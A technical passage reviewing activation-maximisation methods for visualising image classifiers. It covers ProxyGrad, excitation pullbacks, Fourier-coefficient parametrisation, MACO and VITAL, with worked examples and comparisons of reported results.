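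They measured every final image with the original ReLU network. The approximate mean class scores were as follows:

| Steps | Regularisation | Ordinary gradient | ProxyGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 40 | 50 |
| 10 | Blur and rotation | 30 | 40 |
| 500 | None | 300 | 330 |
| 500 | Blur and rotation | 100 | 130 |

Without regularisation, ProxyGrad's advantage falls from 25 per cent after 10 steps to 10 per cent after 500, so much of the early gain may come from faster progress. With regularisation, the advantage is still 30 per cent after 500 steps. Linse and colleagues attribute the advantage to fewer local maxima and more equal speeds, but they did not test the two explanations separately. Optimisation with the ordinary gradient is slower and may not finish in 500 steps, so longer runs would show whether it catches up.

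Using leaky ReLUs in both the forward and backward passes gave worse results than the unmodified network at every slope, which supports leaving the forward pass unchanged. This is expected, since the optimiser maximises the modified network's score while the experimenter measures the original network's.

ProxyGrad's scores first rose with the slope, then declined. At a slope of 0.3, far above the best range, the images for the class "poncho" contained animal faces. Linse and colleagues also saw such faces for other unrelated classes, and speculate that a large part of ResNet18 processes faces and dominates the altered gradient. Leaky networks with high slopes sometimes produced only a simple repeating texture.

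When s is large enough, most of the update can come from inactive units, which currently contribute nothing to the response. For a rough calculation, suppose that 10 of 100 units in a layer are active and that all 100 receive gradients of the same size. The inactive units then account for 40 per cent of the total that the layer passes on when s = 0.075, and 73 per cent when s = 0.3.

### Higher activation and better explanations

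ProxyGrad's update is not the gradient of the target, so it need not raise the response even with tiny steps. It can cross a valley to a higher peak, as in the single-pixel function, but it can also leave a good peak for a worse one. Consider

f(x) = max(0, x − 0.9) + max(0, −0.2x).

The best pixel value is −1, with a response of 0.2, while a white pixel gives only 0.1. Ordinary gradient ascent from −0.5 reaches −1. ProxyGrad with s = 0.3 moves in the other direction, because the inactive first term contributes 0.3 to the gradient and the active second term contributes −0.2. It ends at 1 with a response of 0.1, the same as at the start.

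A researcher can guard against this by recording the original network's response at every step and keeping the best image. They could also finish the run with the ordinary gradient, which would at least bring the image closer to a real local maximum. If the response then rose sharply, ProxyGrad's final image would not have been close to a peak.

Even a real improvement in the response does not make the image a better explanation. In the table above, images without regularisation score two to three times as high after 500 steps as those with it, yet unregularised images usually look more like noise. Linse and colleagues compared images by eye after 2,500 steps at a slope of 0.075, and found cleaner textures and more distinct shapes with ProxyGrad. They did not test whether the images help people predict which photographs activate a class. The animal faces for "poncho" are a reason for caution,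 because recognisable content can come from the altered gradient and have little to do with the class.

The experiment also provides little evidence about hidden units that are inactive at the start, because ResNet18's class scores do not pass through a ReLU and so the target always supplied a gradient. In principle, ProxyGrad should easily activate a single stalled unit. For the unit with z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, it gives the gradient s(2, −1), and dividing by the norm removes the factor s. Starting at z = −1, two steps of length 0.25 activate the unit. However, like Lucid's redirected gradient, ProxyGrad does not help with TopK or JumpReLU features.

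Linse and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test other activation functions or optimisers, and that the user has to find a suitable slope by trial and error. In preliminary experiments, the type of pooling also strongly affected the images. All the published visualisations come from one architecture, ResNet18, so the best slope for it may not suit another network.

### Smooth slopes and excitation pullbacks

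Linse and Martinetz were also among the authors of *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025), which applies the idea to training a network's weights. Its method, SUGAR, uses a ReLU going forward and the slope of a smooth function going backward. The most successful choice was a new function called B-SiLU,

(z + 1.67)σ(z) − 0.835,

where σ is the sigmoid. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of 56.5 per cent with SUGAR and 49.0 per cent with B-SiLU in both directions. With leaky ReLUs, the corresponding figures were 43.4 and 43.7 per cent, so ProxyGrad's constant slope gave no benefit there. In 2024, Linse and colleagues had obtained mixed results with ProxyGrad in training. It raised ResNet18's accuracy from 56.0 to 62.9 per cent on one dataset but hardly changed it on another.

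A slope that works well for training may not work well for visualisation. B-SiLU's slope is about 0.4 at z = −1 but becomes slightly negative below −2.7. In activation maximisation, the negative slope would push strongly inactive units further from activating, as GELU's does.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) use a slope for visualisation that depends on how close a unit is to becoming active. In the backward pass, they multiply the gradient at each ReLU by σ(z/τ), where z is the ReLU's input and the temperature τ is a constant. With τ = 0.3, a unit at z = −0.3 passes on 27 per cent of its gradient and a unit at z = −1.2 only 2 per cent, whereas ProxyGrad would pass on the same fraction for both. An active unit at z = 0.3 passes on 73 per cent, whereas both ProxyGrad and the ordinary rule would pass on all of it.

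The reason for this rule is that a small change to the image could switch a unit with z near zero on or off. If one averaged the gradient over many similar images, such a unit would pass it on in some of them and block it in others. The smooth factor approximates this average in a single backward pass. Satkiewicz and colleagues call the resulting direction an excitation pullback, or a soft pullback in a revised version of the paper. They also soften max-pooling, so that positions other than the maximum receive part of the gradient.

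Their ascent starts from a photograph and takes normalised steps of length 20. After ten steps towards "ostrich", necks, eyes and beaks appear in photographs that had no ostriches in them. With the same settings, the ordinary gradient mostly adds noise. *Feature Accentuation* also starts from photographs, but according to Satkiewicz and colleagues it needs strong regularisation and up to 100 steps.

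In a quantitative test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the change to each photograph after five steps served as the explanation of the network's output. One measure, infidelity, compares the actual effect of disturbing the image with the effect predicted from the explanation, and lower is better. On ResNet50 it averaged 5.4 with pullbacks and 29.5 with ordinary gradients. Pullbacks also did better on VGG11 and on a vision transformer, so the evidence for them is broader than that for ProxyGrad, which was tested on a single architecture.

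However, on ResNet50, the average similarity between the explanations for the target class and for a random class was 0.21 with pullbacks and close to zero with gradients. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that this is because related classes share visual features, which is plausible. But Nie and colleagues had found a much stronger similarity between explanations for different classes in guided backpropagation, where it meant that the picture came mainly from the photograph.

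None of these measures is the activation that the ascent reached, and none of the runs started from noise, so the experiments do not confirm that ProxyGrad finds higher peaks from random starts. Pullbacks also depend on the weights. Satkiewicz and colleagues found it harder to obtain images of the same quality with a newer set of ResNet50 weights, at least when they used one temperature for all units. They suspect that the newer training procedure changed the distribution of pre-activations. If so, users would have to adjust the temperature for each model.

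## Optimising Fourier coefficients instead of pixels

ProxyGrad and excitation pullbacks redirect the ascent by altering the gradient inside the network. A change of variables also redirects the ascent, but it uses the network's exact gradient, so a small enough step still raises the response. The most widely used one describes the image by its Fourier coefficients. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of the images in *Feature Visualization* this way.

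### From coefficients to an image

A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of parallel light and dark bands with a direction and a frequency ν, measured in cycles per pixel. A wave that repeats every 128 pixels has a frequency of 1/128. The finest horizontal or vertical wave alternates from one pixel to the next and has a frequency of 1/2. Each wave has a Fourier coefficient, a complex number that gives its strength (amplitude) and position (phase). The inverse transform adds up the waves and returns the image.

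In the code of Visual, which follows Lucid, an image of width w and height h comes about in five steps:

1. For each wave, draw three random complex coefficients θ, one for each of three colour variables. Their real and imaginary parts come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01.
2. Multiply each coefficient by s = √(wh) / max(ν, 1/max(w, h)).
3. Apply the inverse Fourier transform, which gives three layers of real numbers, and divide them by 4.
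4. At every pixel, mix the three layers into red, green and blue with a fixed 3-by-3 matrix M.
5. Apply a sigmoid, so that every value lies between 0 and 1.

The complete parametrisation is

x = σ(M F⁻¹(s ∘ θ) / 4),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform and σ the sigmoid. The optimiser adjusts θ and leaves everything else fixed. ryanholbrook (2021), in *Optimization Visualization*, adapted Lucid's code for the Keras framework and has the same scale, the same division by 4 and the same colour matrix.

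For an image of 128 by 128 pixels, s is 16,384 for the longest waves and 256 for the finest horizontal or vertical ones, a ratio of 64. The maximum in the denominator keeps the scale finite for the average brightness, whose frequency is zero. The software's inverse transform divides by wh, whereas a transform that preserves lengths would divide by √(wh). The factor √(wh) compensates for this difference. Neither version of the code includes an explanation for the division by 4.

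The scaling is meant to give the optimiser variables that are uncorrelated and equally large across photographs. Neighbouring pixels are correlated because they usually have similar values. Suppose two pixels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.98. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are uncorrelated and have variances of 1.98 and 0.02. Dividing each by its standard deviation then makes them equally large. Together, these two steps are called whitening. In a whole image, the coefficients of the waves are likewise uncorrelated, as long as the correlation between two pixels depends only on their relative position. Amplitudes in photographs fall roughly in proportion to 1/ν, so with the scale s a typical photograph has coefficients θ of similar size at every frequency.

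### Mixing the colours

Colours need the same treatment, since a pixel with a lot of red usually has a lot of green and blue too. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and say that they removed them with a Cholesky decomposition. This writes the covariance matrix C as LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal. The matrix in the code has a different form:

| | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 |
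|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Green | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Blue | 0.27 | −0.09 | 0.03 |

The first variable changes all three colours almost equally, so it controls brightness. The second shifts the balance between red and blue, and the third shifts the balance between green and the other two. The matrix's columns have lengths of 0.46, 0.13 and 0.06, and the code divides the whole matrix by the largest of these. A change in the first variable therefore alters the colours about 7.5 times as much as an equal change in the third.

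The matrix isn't triangular, so it can't be a Cholesky factor. Its name in the code refers to a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the colours vary most. In *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset* (2020), an online discussion among programmers, Alexander Chebykin reports that squaring the matrix gives the covariance he measured, up to a constant factor. The implied correlations are 0.91 between red and green, 0.91 between green and blue, and 0.79 between red and blue. So the code does what the article describes, but with a different factorisation.

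### The scaling as a preconditioner

Preconditioning means multiplying the gradient ∇f by a matrix P before each step, so that the optimiser moves faster in some directions than in others. By the chain rule, a gradient step of size η in the parameters θ changes the image x by approximately ηJJᵀ∇f, where J is the Jacobian of x with respect to θ. This is a preconditioned step with P = JJᵀ, and the formula is exact if the parametrisation is linear, x = Jθ. Conversely, any positive definite matrix P can be written as JJᵀ, so *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* treats preconditioning and reparametrisation as two descriptions of one technique.

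For two pixels, let θ₁ control the direction (1, 1)/√2, in which both brighten together, and let θ₂ control the difference direction (1, −1)/√2, scaled by 0.1. This is close to the right scaling for pixels with a correlation of 0.98. Then

JJᵀ = ½ [1 1; 1 1] + 0.01 × ½ [1 −1; −1 1],

where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. If the network's gradient is (1, 0), only the first pixel matters to the response, and ordinary gradient ascent would change only that pixel. With the new variables, the common part of the gradient contributes (0.5, 0.5) and the difference contributes (0.005, −0.005). The image moves by (0.505, 0.495) times the step size, so the second pixel brightens almost as much as the first.

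In a full image, the matrix JJᵀ multiplies each wave in the gradient by a number proportional to s². At 128 by 128 pixels, this number is 64², or 4,096, times larger for the longest waves than for the finest horizontal and vertical ones. These factors are exact for the image before the sigmoid. The sigmoid multiplies by its slope at each pixel twice, once as the gradient passes back to θ and again as the update passes forward to the image.

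All of this comes from the frequency scaling. Without it, a Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates, apart from a constant factor, so JJᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix and plain gradient ascent follows the same path as on pixels. Zhu and Cangelosi write their image as x = F⁻¹(z), with no frequency scaling, and update z by plain gradient ascent. As printed, this is equivalent to ascent on pixels with a different step size, although they say it inherently suppresses high-frequency artefacts. Any improvement would have to come from their random transformations, or from a scaling or optimiser that the formula leaves out.

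### The same peaks, but a different destination

An invertible J leaves every peak in place, because Jᵀ∇f is zero only where ∇f is zero. The actual parametrisation differs slightly from this case. The software stores 16,640 numbers for the 16,384 values in a layer of 128 by 128 pixels, but the extra numbers don't matter because the software can still produce every layer. The sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so an optimiser can only approach a peak that has completely black or white pixels.

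A function with two peaks illustrates how the destination can still change. Let a be the common brightness of two pixels and b their difference, and let the response be

f = a² + b² − (a⁴ + b⁴)/2 − 2a²b².

From positive a and b, gradient ascent can end at (1, 0), a uniform image, or at (0, 1), an image with pure contrast. Both peaks have height 0.5. The gradient's components are 2a(1 − a² − 2b²) and 2b(1 − b² − 2a²), so a large value of either variable pushes the other towards zero.

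At the start (0.1, 0.2), the gradient is about (0.18, 0.38). In ordinary gradient ascent, b grows faster and the run ends at (0, 1), an image with contrast. If we keep the same function and starting image but give the difference direction a scale of 0.1, each step in b is 100 times smaller. Now a comes close to 1 while b is still about 0.2. The gradient in b then turns negative, b slowly shrinks, and the run ends at (1, 0), an image without contrast.

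### Why Adam depends on the variables

Olah and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.05 instead of plain gradient ascent. On its first step, Adam moves every variable with a non-zero gradient up or down by about the learning rate η, regardless of the gradient's size. The result therefore depends on whether the variables are pixels or Fourier coefficients, even without any scaling.

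Suppose the gradient for two pixels is (1, 0.2). If the variables are the pixels, Adam moves the image by (η, η), which brightens both pixels. If the variables are instead the pixels' sum and difference, each divided by √2, the gradients are 0.85 and 0.57. Adam then increases both variables by η, which moves the image by (1.41η, 0) and brightens only the first pixel. Plain gradient ascent would move the image by (η, 0.2η) in both cases.

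Adam also weakens the effect of the frequency scaling. It cancels the size of each coefficient's gradient, including one factor of s, so the first step changes a wave by an amount proportional to s instead of s². The first change to the image before the sigmoid therefore has amplitudes that fall as 1/ν, as in a photograph, even if the network's gradient is mostly fine speckle. With pixels as variables, Adam's first step raises or lowers every value by the same amount, which adds speckle where the direction flips from pixel to pixel. Olah and colleagues compared several directions of steepest descent for one objective. Limiting the largest change to any pixel, which also makes every pixel change by the same amount, increased high frequencies, whereas using decorrelated variables reduced them.

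The choice of colour matrix matters for the same reason. A Cholesky factor and the matrix in the code can have the same product MMᵀ. Plain gradient ascent then follows the same path with either matrix, but Adam does not, because the two matrices define different colour variables. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the resulting images.

### How the variables shape the starting image

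The parametrisation also determines what random noise looks like. Noise of equal variance in all the coefficients θ gives long waves larger amplitudes than short ones, so the starting image has soft, cloudy patches. At 128 by 128 pixels, neighbouring pixels have a correlation of about 0.76 before colour mixing, and waves with a horizontal or vertical frequency above 1/4 cycles per pixel account for about 15 per cent of the variance. With independent noise of equal variance in every pixel, the correlation is zero and these fine waves account for 75 per cent of the variance.

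With the default settings, a viewer could not tell the starting image from plain mid-grey. A standard deviation of 0.01 in the coefficients produces colour values that differ from mid-grey by about 0.003, less than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Adam's learning rate of 0.05 is five times that standard deviation, so the first step is larger than most of the starting noise. The noise still determines the first gradient, and therefore the direction of that step.

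Switching between Fourier coefficients and pixels also changes the starting image, which can distort comparisons of the two parametrisations. In Visual, switching from Fourier coefficients to pixels raises the standard deviation of the noise from 0.01 to 1. After colour mixing and the sigmoid, this gives colour values that vary by about 0.14 around mid-grey. The pixel option in ryanholbrook's code draws values between 0 and 1 before the colour mixing and the sigmoid, so the run starts from lighter, slightly reddish noise. Lucent uses a standard deviation of 0.01 for both parametrisations, which makes the comparison fairer, though the starting images still differ.

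Optimisation can also stall when it starts this close to grey. In Lucent's tutorial, a run for one InceptionV1 channel without random transformations ended with a plain grey image, and stronger starting noise fixed this. The maintainers think the optimiser could not find a better image nearby. This would happen if the channel were inactive. With the transformations on, the same channel gave a normal image, so transformations can sometimes get a run started even from an almost uniform image.

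### Gradient normalisation in DeepDream

Researchers first adjusted the frequencies of the gradient and only later optimised Fourier coefficients. According to *Feature Visualization*, Øygard blurred the gradient in 2015, and Mordvintsev normalised its frequencies in a 2016 version of DeepDream. Mordvintsev used a Laplacian pyramid, which separates an image into bands of detail. The finest band is the difference between the image and a blurred copy, the next is the difference between that copy and a blurrier one, and so on. If the coarse, medium and fine bands of a gradient have typical sizes of 0.1, 1 and 10, dividing each band by its own size gives all three a typical size of 1. The optimiser then adds the bands back together and uses the sum for its step.

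Mordvintsev found that this radically changed the images. Olah later reinterpreted it as gradient ascent with adaptive step sizes in a different basis, and the two then tried various ways of parametrising images. Blurring the gradient is the simpler case, because it multiplies each wave in the gradient by a fixed number. A blur that keeps 10 per cent of a wave is equivalent to optimising that wave's coefficient with a scale of √0.1, or about 0.32.

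Blurring the gradient only delays fine detail, whereas blurring the image, which is an ordinary regulariser, limits it throughout the run. Suppose the network's gradient adds 1 to the amplitude of a fine wave at every step, and the blur keeps 10 per cent of that wave. If the blur acts on the image after each step, the amplitude settles at 0.11 however long the run lasts. If it acts on the gradient, the amplitude grows by 0.1 per step and reaches 10 after 100 steps. An edge that the gradient consistently strengthens can therefore still develop when the gradient is blurred.

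### Faster ascent or regularisation

Olah and colleagues made their published images by optimising the Fourier and colour variables with Adam for 2,560 steps, using the random shifts, scalings and rotations described earlier. They padded the image by 16 pixels before these transformations to avoid edge artefacts, and cropped the padding afterwards.

Their evidence for the new variables is a side-by-side comparison of images. They judged that the decorrelated versions seemed much better and developed faster, and that random transformations improved them further. They also warned that a fair comparison is hard because each method has its own best settings. For example, a learning rate of 0.05 has a different effect on a pixel than on a scaled coefficient.

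*Feature Visualization* also leaves open whether the preconditioner only speeds up the ascent or also acts as a regulariser by leading to different peaks. Ordinary gradient ascent seemed to keep improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that it was still approaching the same peaks. But the preconditioner seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with all other regularisers switched off.

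These two observations are compatible, because a run that stops early can look regularised. Suppose a coarse wave and a fine wave both start at 0, have their optimum at 1 and contribute equally to the response. The fine wave has a scale of 0.1, so if each step covers 5 per cent of the remaining distance for the coarse wave, it covers 0.05 per cent for the fine one. After 100 steps the coarse wave has covered 99 per cent of the distance and the fine wave 5 per cent, so the image is smooth. After 10,000 steps the fine wave has also covered 99 per cent, and the image is no longer smooth.

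When the objective has several peaks, the difference can also be permanent, as in the brightness-and-contrast example. One could test which explanation applies by continuing the run on pixels from a finished Fourier image, with the same objective and small steps of plain gradient ascent. If speckle appeared and the response kept rising, the smooth image had not been at a peak. If little changed, the preconditioner had led the run to a smooth peak.

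*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* reports a related success in style transfer, which redraws one picture in the visual style of another. Almost all style transfer had relied on variants of the VGG classifier because other architectures gave poor results. Optimising scaled Fourier coefficients instead of pixels, with the same style objective, produced appealing images from a network that had not otherwise done so. The article suggests that checkerboard patterns in the gradients of newer networks may disturb optimisation on pixels. This evidence is also visual, but it suggests that the choice of variables to optimise affects results for more than one kind of objective.

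### Use in 2025 and 2026

Lucent, a PyTorch library, still optimises scaled Fourier coefficients with decorrelated colours by default. Its standard transformations differ somewhat from the published ones, with 12 pixels of grey padding, scaling by up to 10 per cent and rotations of up to 10 degrees. Torchelie, another PyTorch library, has the same parametrisation and colour defaults, according to its reference page *Data Learning*, but uses stronger starting noise, with a standard deviation of 0.06.

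Researchers still use the method. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, extended an Inception V3 classifier to predict activity in the human visual cortex. They started from random noise and optimised images in Fourier space for 2,500 steps, with random transformations. They then showed some of the images to people in a brain scanner. For both people in the main test, four of five target regions responded more to images optimised for that region than to images optimised for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in one for the other.

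A brain that was not used in the optimisation is unlikely to respond selectively to patterns that exploit quirks of one classifier. The result is therefore good evidence that images made this way can contain real visual features. Shinkle and Lescroart did not also make images by optimising pixels, so their experiment does not show how much the Fourier variables contributed.

Some recent work still optimises pixels directly. Linse and colleagues did so in their 2024 tests of ProxyGrad, and Flovik did so in 2025 to visualise sparse autoencoder features. Both needed other regularisers to make the image smooth.

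### Measured comparisons with pixels

*Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) aims to infer from a finished visualisation which objective the optimiser maximised. It compares pixels, unscaled Fourier coefficients and Fourier coefficients scaled by frequency. The three parametrisations gave images of notably different quality, but the inferred objectives were equally good. An image that looks poor to a person can therefore contain as much information about its objective as a clear one, at least for a program with access to the network.

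Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) measured image quality directly in the paper that introduced MACO, *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They produced 500 images per network, each for the logit of one ImageNet class, and used the same ten random transformations for pixels and for Fourier coefficients. Their plausibility score measures how far an image lies from photographs of its class in a network's intermediate layers. FID compares the distribution of the images with that of photographs. Lower scores are better on both measures.

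| Network | Plausibility, pixels | Plausibility, Fourier | FID, pixels | FID, Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,866 | 1,815 | 247 | 250 |
| ViT | 1,920 | 1,817 | 269 | 258 |
| ResNetV2 | 1,933 | 1,837 | 346 | 318 |

Optimising Fourier coefficients gave better plausibility scores than optimising pixels on all three networks, but only by 3 to 5 per cent. FID was better on two networks and slightly worse on the third. These gains are small compared with the striking improvement Olah and colleagues saw in InceptionV1. One reason may be that strong random transformations already remove much of the noise that the scaling would otherwise suppress. The networks are also newer and deeper, and both methods may work badly on them.

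In a separate test on FlexiViT, Fel and colleagues switched off the transformations and kept the Fourier variables. The average logit rose from 3.2 to 12.4, but FID worsened from 259 to 313. The transformations had been lowering the response considerably, and the Fourier variables alone did not keep the images close to photographs.

Fel and colleagues tested whether such images help people predict what activates the class outputs of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Each of the 174 participants saw visualisations for a class, or none, and then chose which of two copies of a photograph, with different parts hidden, would activate the class's output more. The study found no significant difference between people who had seen images made with Fourier coefficients and people who had seen no visualisation. This does not prove that the Fourier images were useless, and the study had no group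 with pixel-optimised images, but the result does make the Fourier images' better appearance weak evidence that they are better explanations.

Fel and colleagues also averaged the spectra of ten Fourier-optimised images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using a vision transformer, and found much more energy at high frequencies than in photographs. They had not seen this in older networks such as VGG. They suspect that the frequency scaling stops working in very deep models, where high frequencies eventually get through any added transformations. A preconditioner cannot prevent this because it slows the growth of fine waves without limiting their amplitude. MACO fixes every wave's amplitude in advance.

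## Fixing the amplitude spectrum

MACO stands for magnitude-constrained optimisation, where "magnitude" means amplitude. Fel and colleagues developed it for networks in which frequency scaling no longer keeps fine patterns out of the image.

### Moving a wave without strengthening it

MACO computes the image as

x = F⁻¹(r·exp(iφ)),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, r holds the amplitude of every wave and φ holds the phases. Each amplitude in r is that wave's average over a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet. The optimiser changes only φ, so it has half as many variables as before, and the user has no frequency scale or penalty weight to choose.

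Consider a row of four pixels and one wave that completes a single cycle across it. With an amplitude of 0.2, the pixel values are

0.2 × (cos φ, −sin φ, −cos φ, sin φ).

Suppose the target is the fourth pixel minus the second, which equals 0.4 sin φ. At φ = 0 the row is (0.2, 0, −0.2, 0) and the response is 0. Gradient ascent increases φ to 90°, where the row is (0, −0.2, 0, 0.2) and the response is 0.4. This moves the light band from the first pixel to the fourth, and ascent stops there because only the phase can change. The pixel gradient is still (0, −1, 0, 1), so a stronger wave would raise the response further. Ordinary Fourier ascent would keep strengthening the wave until the run ended.

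The end point in this example is not a peak of the original response. Unlike the scaled Fourier method, MACO also stops at images that only a change of amplitude could improve.

### The starting phases

With the amplitudes fixed, the phases alone determine the starting image. If every phase is zero, all the waves have a crest at the same corner, which becomes a bright spot. Phases drawn uniformly from the full circle scatter the crests and give cloudy noise with about the contrast of a photograph. A narrower distribution gives a mixture of the noise and the spot. If the phases are drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one radian, the waves keep on average 61 per cent of their height at the corner, so the spot remains.

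Unlike the default Fourier runs, MACO therefore does not start from a nearly uniform grey image. Edge detectors in the first layers can respond from the first step, which should make stalled runs rarer. A ReLU or TopK function at the target can still block the gradient.

Fel and colleagues ran 256 steps of NAdam, a variant of Adam, with a learning rate of 1.0. The first step moves each phase by about one radian, or a sixth of a cycle, so a few steps can rearrange most of the starting noise. At each step they also added weak noise to the image and enlarged a random crop, on average a quarter of the image's size. The Xplique library implements the method, and its reference page, *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*, gives a default of 32 crops per step. Their average size shrinks from 50 to 5 per cent of the image, so early steps mostly shape the layout and late ones the detail. For display,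 MACO adds up the pixel gradients over the run and makes regions with small totals transparent.

### Which images remain reachable

Every image that the formula can produce has the same sum of squared pixel values, because that sum depends only on the amplitudes. The image therefore cannot be blank, and its overall contrast cannot grow. It also cannot repeat a pattern exactly. A row that repeats the same four pixels contains only waves that fit a whole number of times into four pixels, so all other waves have zero amplitude. The average spectrum has no zero amplitudes. An image with varied copies of an eye at uneven distances can still have this spectrum.

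Fel and colleagues justify fixing the amplitudes with experiments that suggest people recognise objects mainly by phase. The evidence may be mixed, since the title of one of the five studies they cite calls rapid scene categorisation "an amplitude-based process".

A more serious objection is that an average over all photographs may not suit any one unit. Suppose half the photographs show clear sky, where a certain fine wave has an amplitude of 0, and half show gravel, where it has an amplitude of 0.4. The average is 0.2. MACO then has to put texture in the image for a unit that responds to flat blue, and a viewer may think the unit detects the texture. MACO also gives the wave only half the amplitude it has in real gravel when the unit responds to gravel.

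The constraint applies only to the image as a whole, so one region can be smoother than average if another is rougher. The optimiser might move unwanted texture towards the edges, which random crops cover less often, and the transparency mask might then hide it. Fel and colleagues concede that an informative image may have to depart from the natural spectrum, and that it would then score worse on their metrics. Those metrics apply only to class scores, so they don't measure how well MACO represents hidden units that respond most strongly to flat colour or fine texture. One remedy would be to compute r from the photographs that most activate the unit being visualised.

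### Fel and colleagues' evaluation

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the other two parametrisations on the 500 images per network described earlier. They also gave the images to six other classifiers and counted how often each named the intended class. In the table, lower is better for plausibility and FID, and the last two columns give the range over the six classifiers.

| Network | Plausibility, Fourier / MACO | FID, Fourier / MACO | Recognised, Fourier | Recognised, MACO |
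|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,815 / 1,473 | 250 / 231 | 25–61% | 64–96% |
| ViT | 1,817 / 1,097 | 258 / 242 | 25–62% | 48–84% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,837 / 1,248 | 318 / 313 | 20–64% | 82–97% |

Plausibility improved by 19 to 40 per cent, but FID improved by only 2 to 8 per cent. Both measure how close the images are to photographs, which the constraint was meant to increase, so recognition by other classifiers is the more persuasive result.

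It is less clear that the fixed amplitudes deserve the credit, because MACO also used different transformations. In a separate test on FlexiViT, Fel and colleagues removed MACO's components one after another:

| Version | FID | Mean logit |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 211 | 5.1 |
| Without the transparency mask | 208 | 5.1 |
| Also without crops | 299 | 8.2 |
| Also without noise | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with ten transformations | 259 | 3.2 |
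| Fourier without transformations | 313 | 12.4 |

Without any transformations, MACO's FID is slightly worse than the Fourier method's, although its plausibility score is slightly better (707 against 736). Most of the gain in FID comes from the crops. The logits of 11.7 and 12.4 show that fixing the amplitudes hardly limits the response. An optimiser can apparently find unnatural images that strongly excite the network by changing only the phases. Fel and colleagues did not try the Fourier method with MACO's crops, which would have isolated the effect of the constraint.

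The human test supported MACO more clearly. Participants who saw MACO images chose the right copy of the photograph significantly more often than those who saw Fourier images or none. Their odds of choosing correctly were 2.5 times those of the group that saw no images when the MACO images had no transparency mask, and twice as high when they had one. Someone who would be right in 60 per cent of trials without images would thus be right in about 79 per cent with unmasked MACO images and 75 per cent with masked ones. The difference between the two MACO groups was not significant.

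Fel and colleagues' statistical model assumes that an image helps equally on all three networks, so the result does not show that MACO helps with the vision transformer, the hardest of the three to predict. All the targets were class outputs, such as "peacock" or "broccoli", so a participant who recognised the class could pick the copy in which more of the object was visible. The class name alone might have helped just as much, but no group was tested with only that.

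### VITAL: matching activations instead of maximising them

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a random starting image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of a set of reference photographs, instead of maximising an activation. For a class, the references are 50 random training images of that class. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph. The references therefore depend on the target, whereas MACO uses one average spectrum for every target.

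Suppose a channel has four positions, with values of 3, 0, 5 and 1 in the generated image. VITAL sorts the values in each reference image and averages the sorted lists, which might give 0, 0, 1 and 3. The target for the largest generated value, 5, is then the largest averaged value, 3. The target for the 3 is 1, and the target for both the 1 and the 0 is 0. The loss is the mean squared difference between the values and their targets, (4 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2.25. A pattern that appears twice in the generated image but once in photographs raises this loss, so the method discourages repetition.

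For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues first multiply each activation by an estimate of its contribution to the unit. Otherwise, the image for a unit that detects birds' beaks might be full of grass, because birds often stand on grass.

Their comparison also provides the missing test of MACO's constraint, because they ran the Fourier method with MACO's crops, noise and optimiser. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly by the visualised network and by CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text.

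| Network | Own network: Fourier | MACO | VITAL | CLIP: Fourier | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 99.9 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1 | 66.1 | 100.0 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5 | 9.2 | 99.9 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3 | 44.3 | 99.8 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0 | 24.9 | 89.6 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 |

MACO beat the Fourier method on CLIP's measure for all five networks and on the other measure for four. This suggests that fixed amplitudes help modestly. The shared learning rate of 1.0 may have favoured MACO, as it is 20 times the rate Olah and colleagues used for Fourier coefficients.

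MACO's scores here are surprisingly low. In Fel and colleagues' evaluation, unrelated classifiers recognised 48 to 97 per cent of its images, but here the network each image was optimised for recognised only 9 to 66 per cent. The two evaluations used different networks and image sizes, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but MACO seems sensitive to its settings.

For hidden units, the two older methods ranked in the opposite order. Görgün and colleagues visualised 90 units of ResNet50 and compared each unit's response to the generated images with its response to its 50 strongest photographs. A score of 0.5 would mean that neither set tends to produce the stronger response. MACO scored 0.26, the Fourier method 0.31 and VITAL 0.56. MACO's lower score is consistent with the average spectrum suiting some units badly, but they did not separate the units by what they detect. Although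 both older methods maximise activation, their images usually activated the units less than the photographs did. One reason may be that these methods optimise enlarged crops, so the pattern appears too small when the unit receives the whole image.

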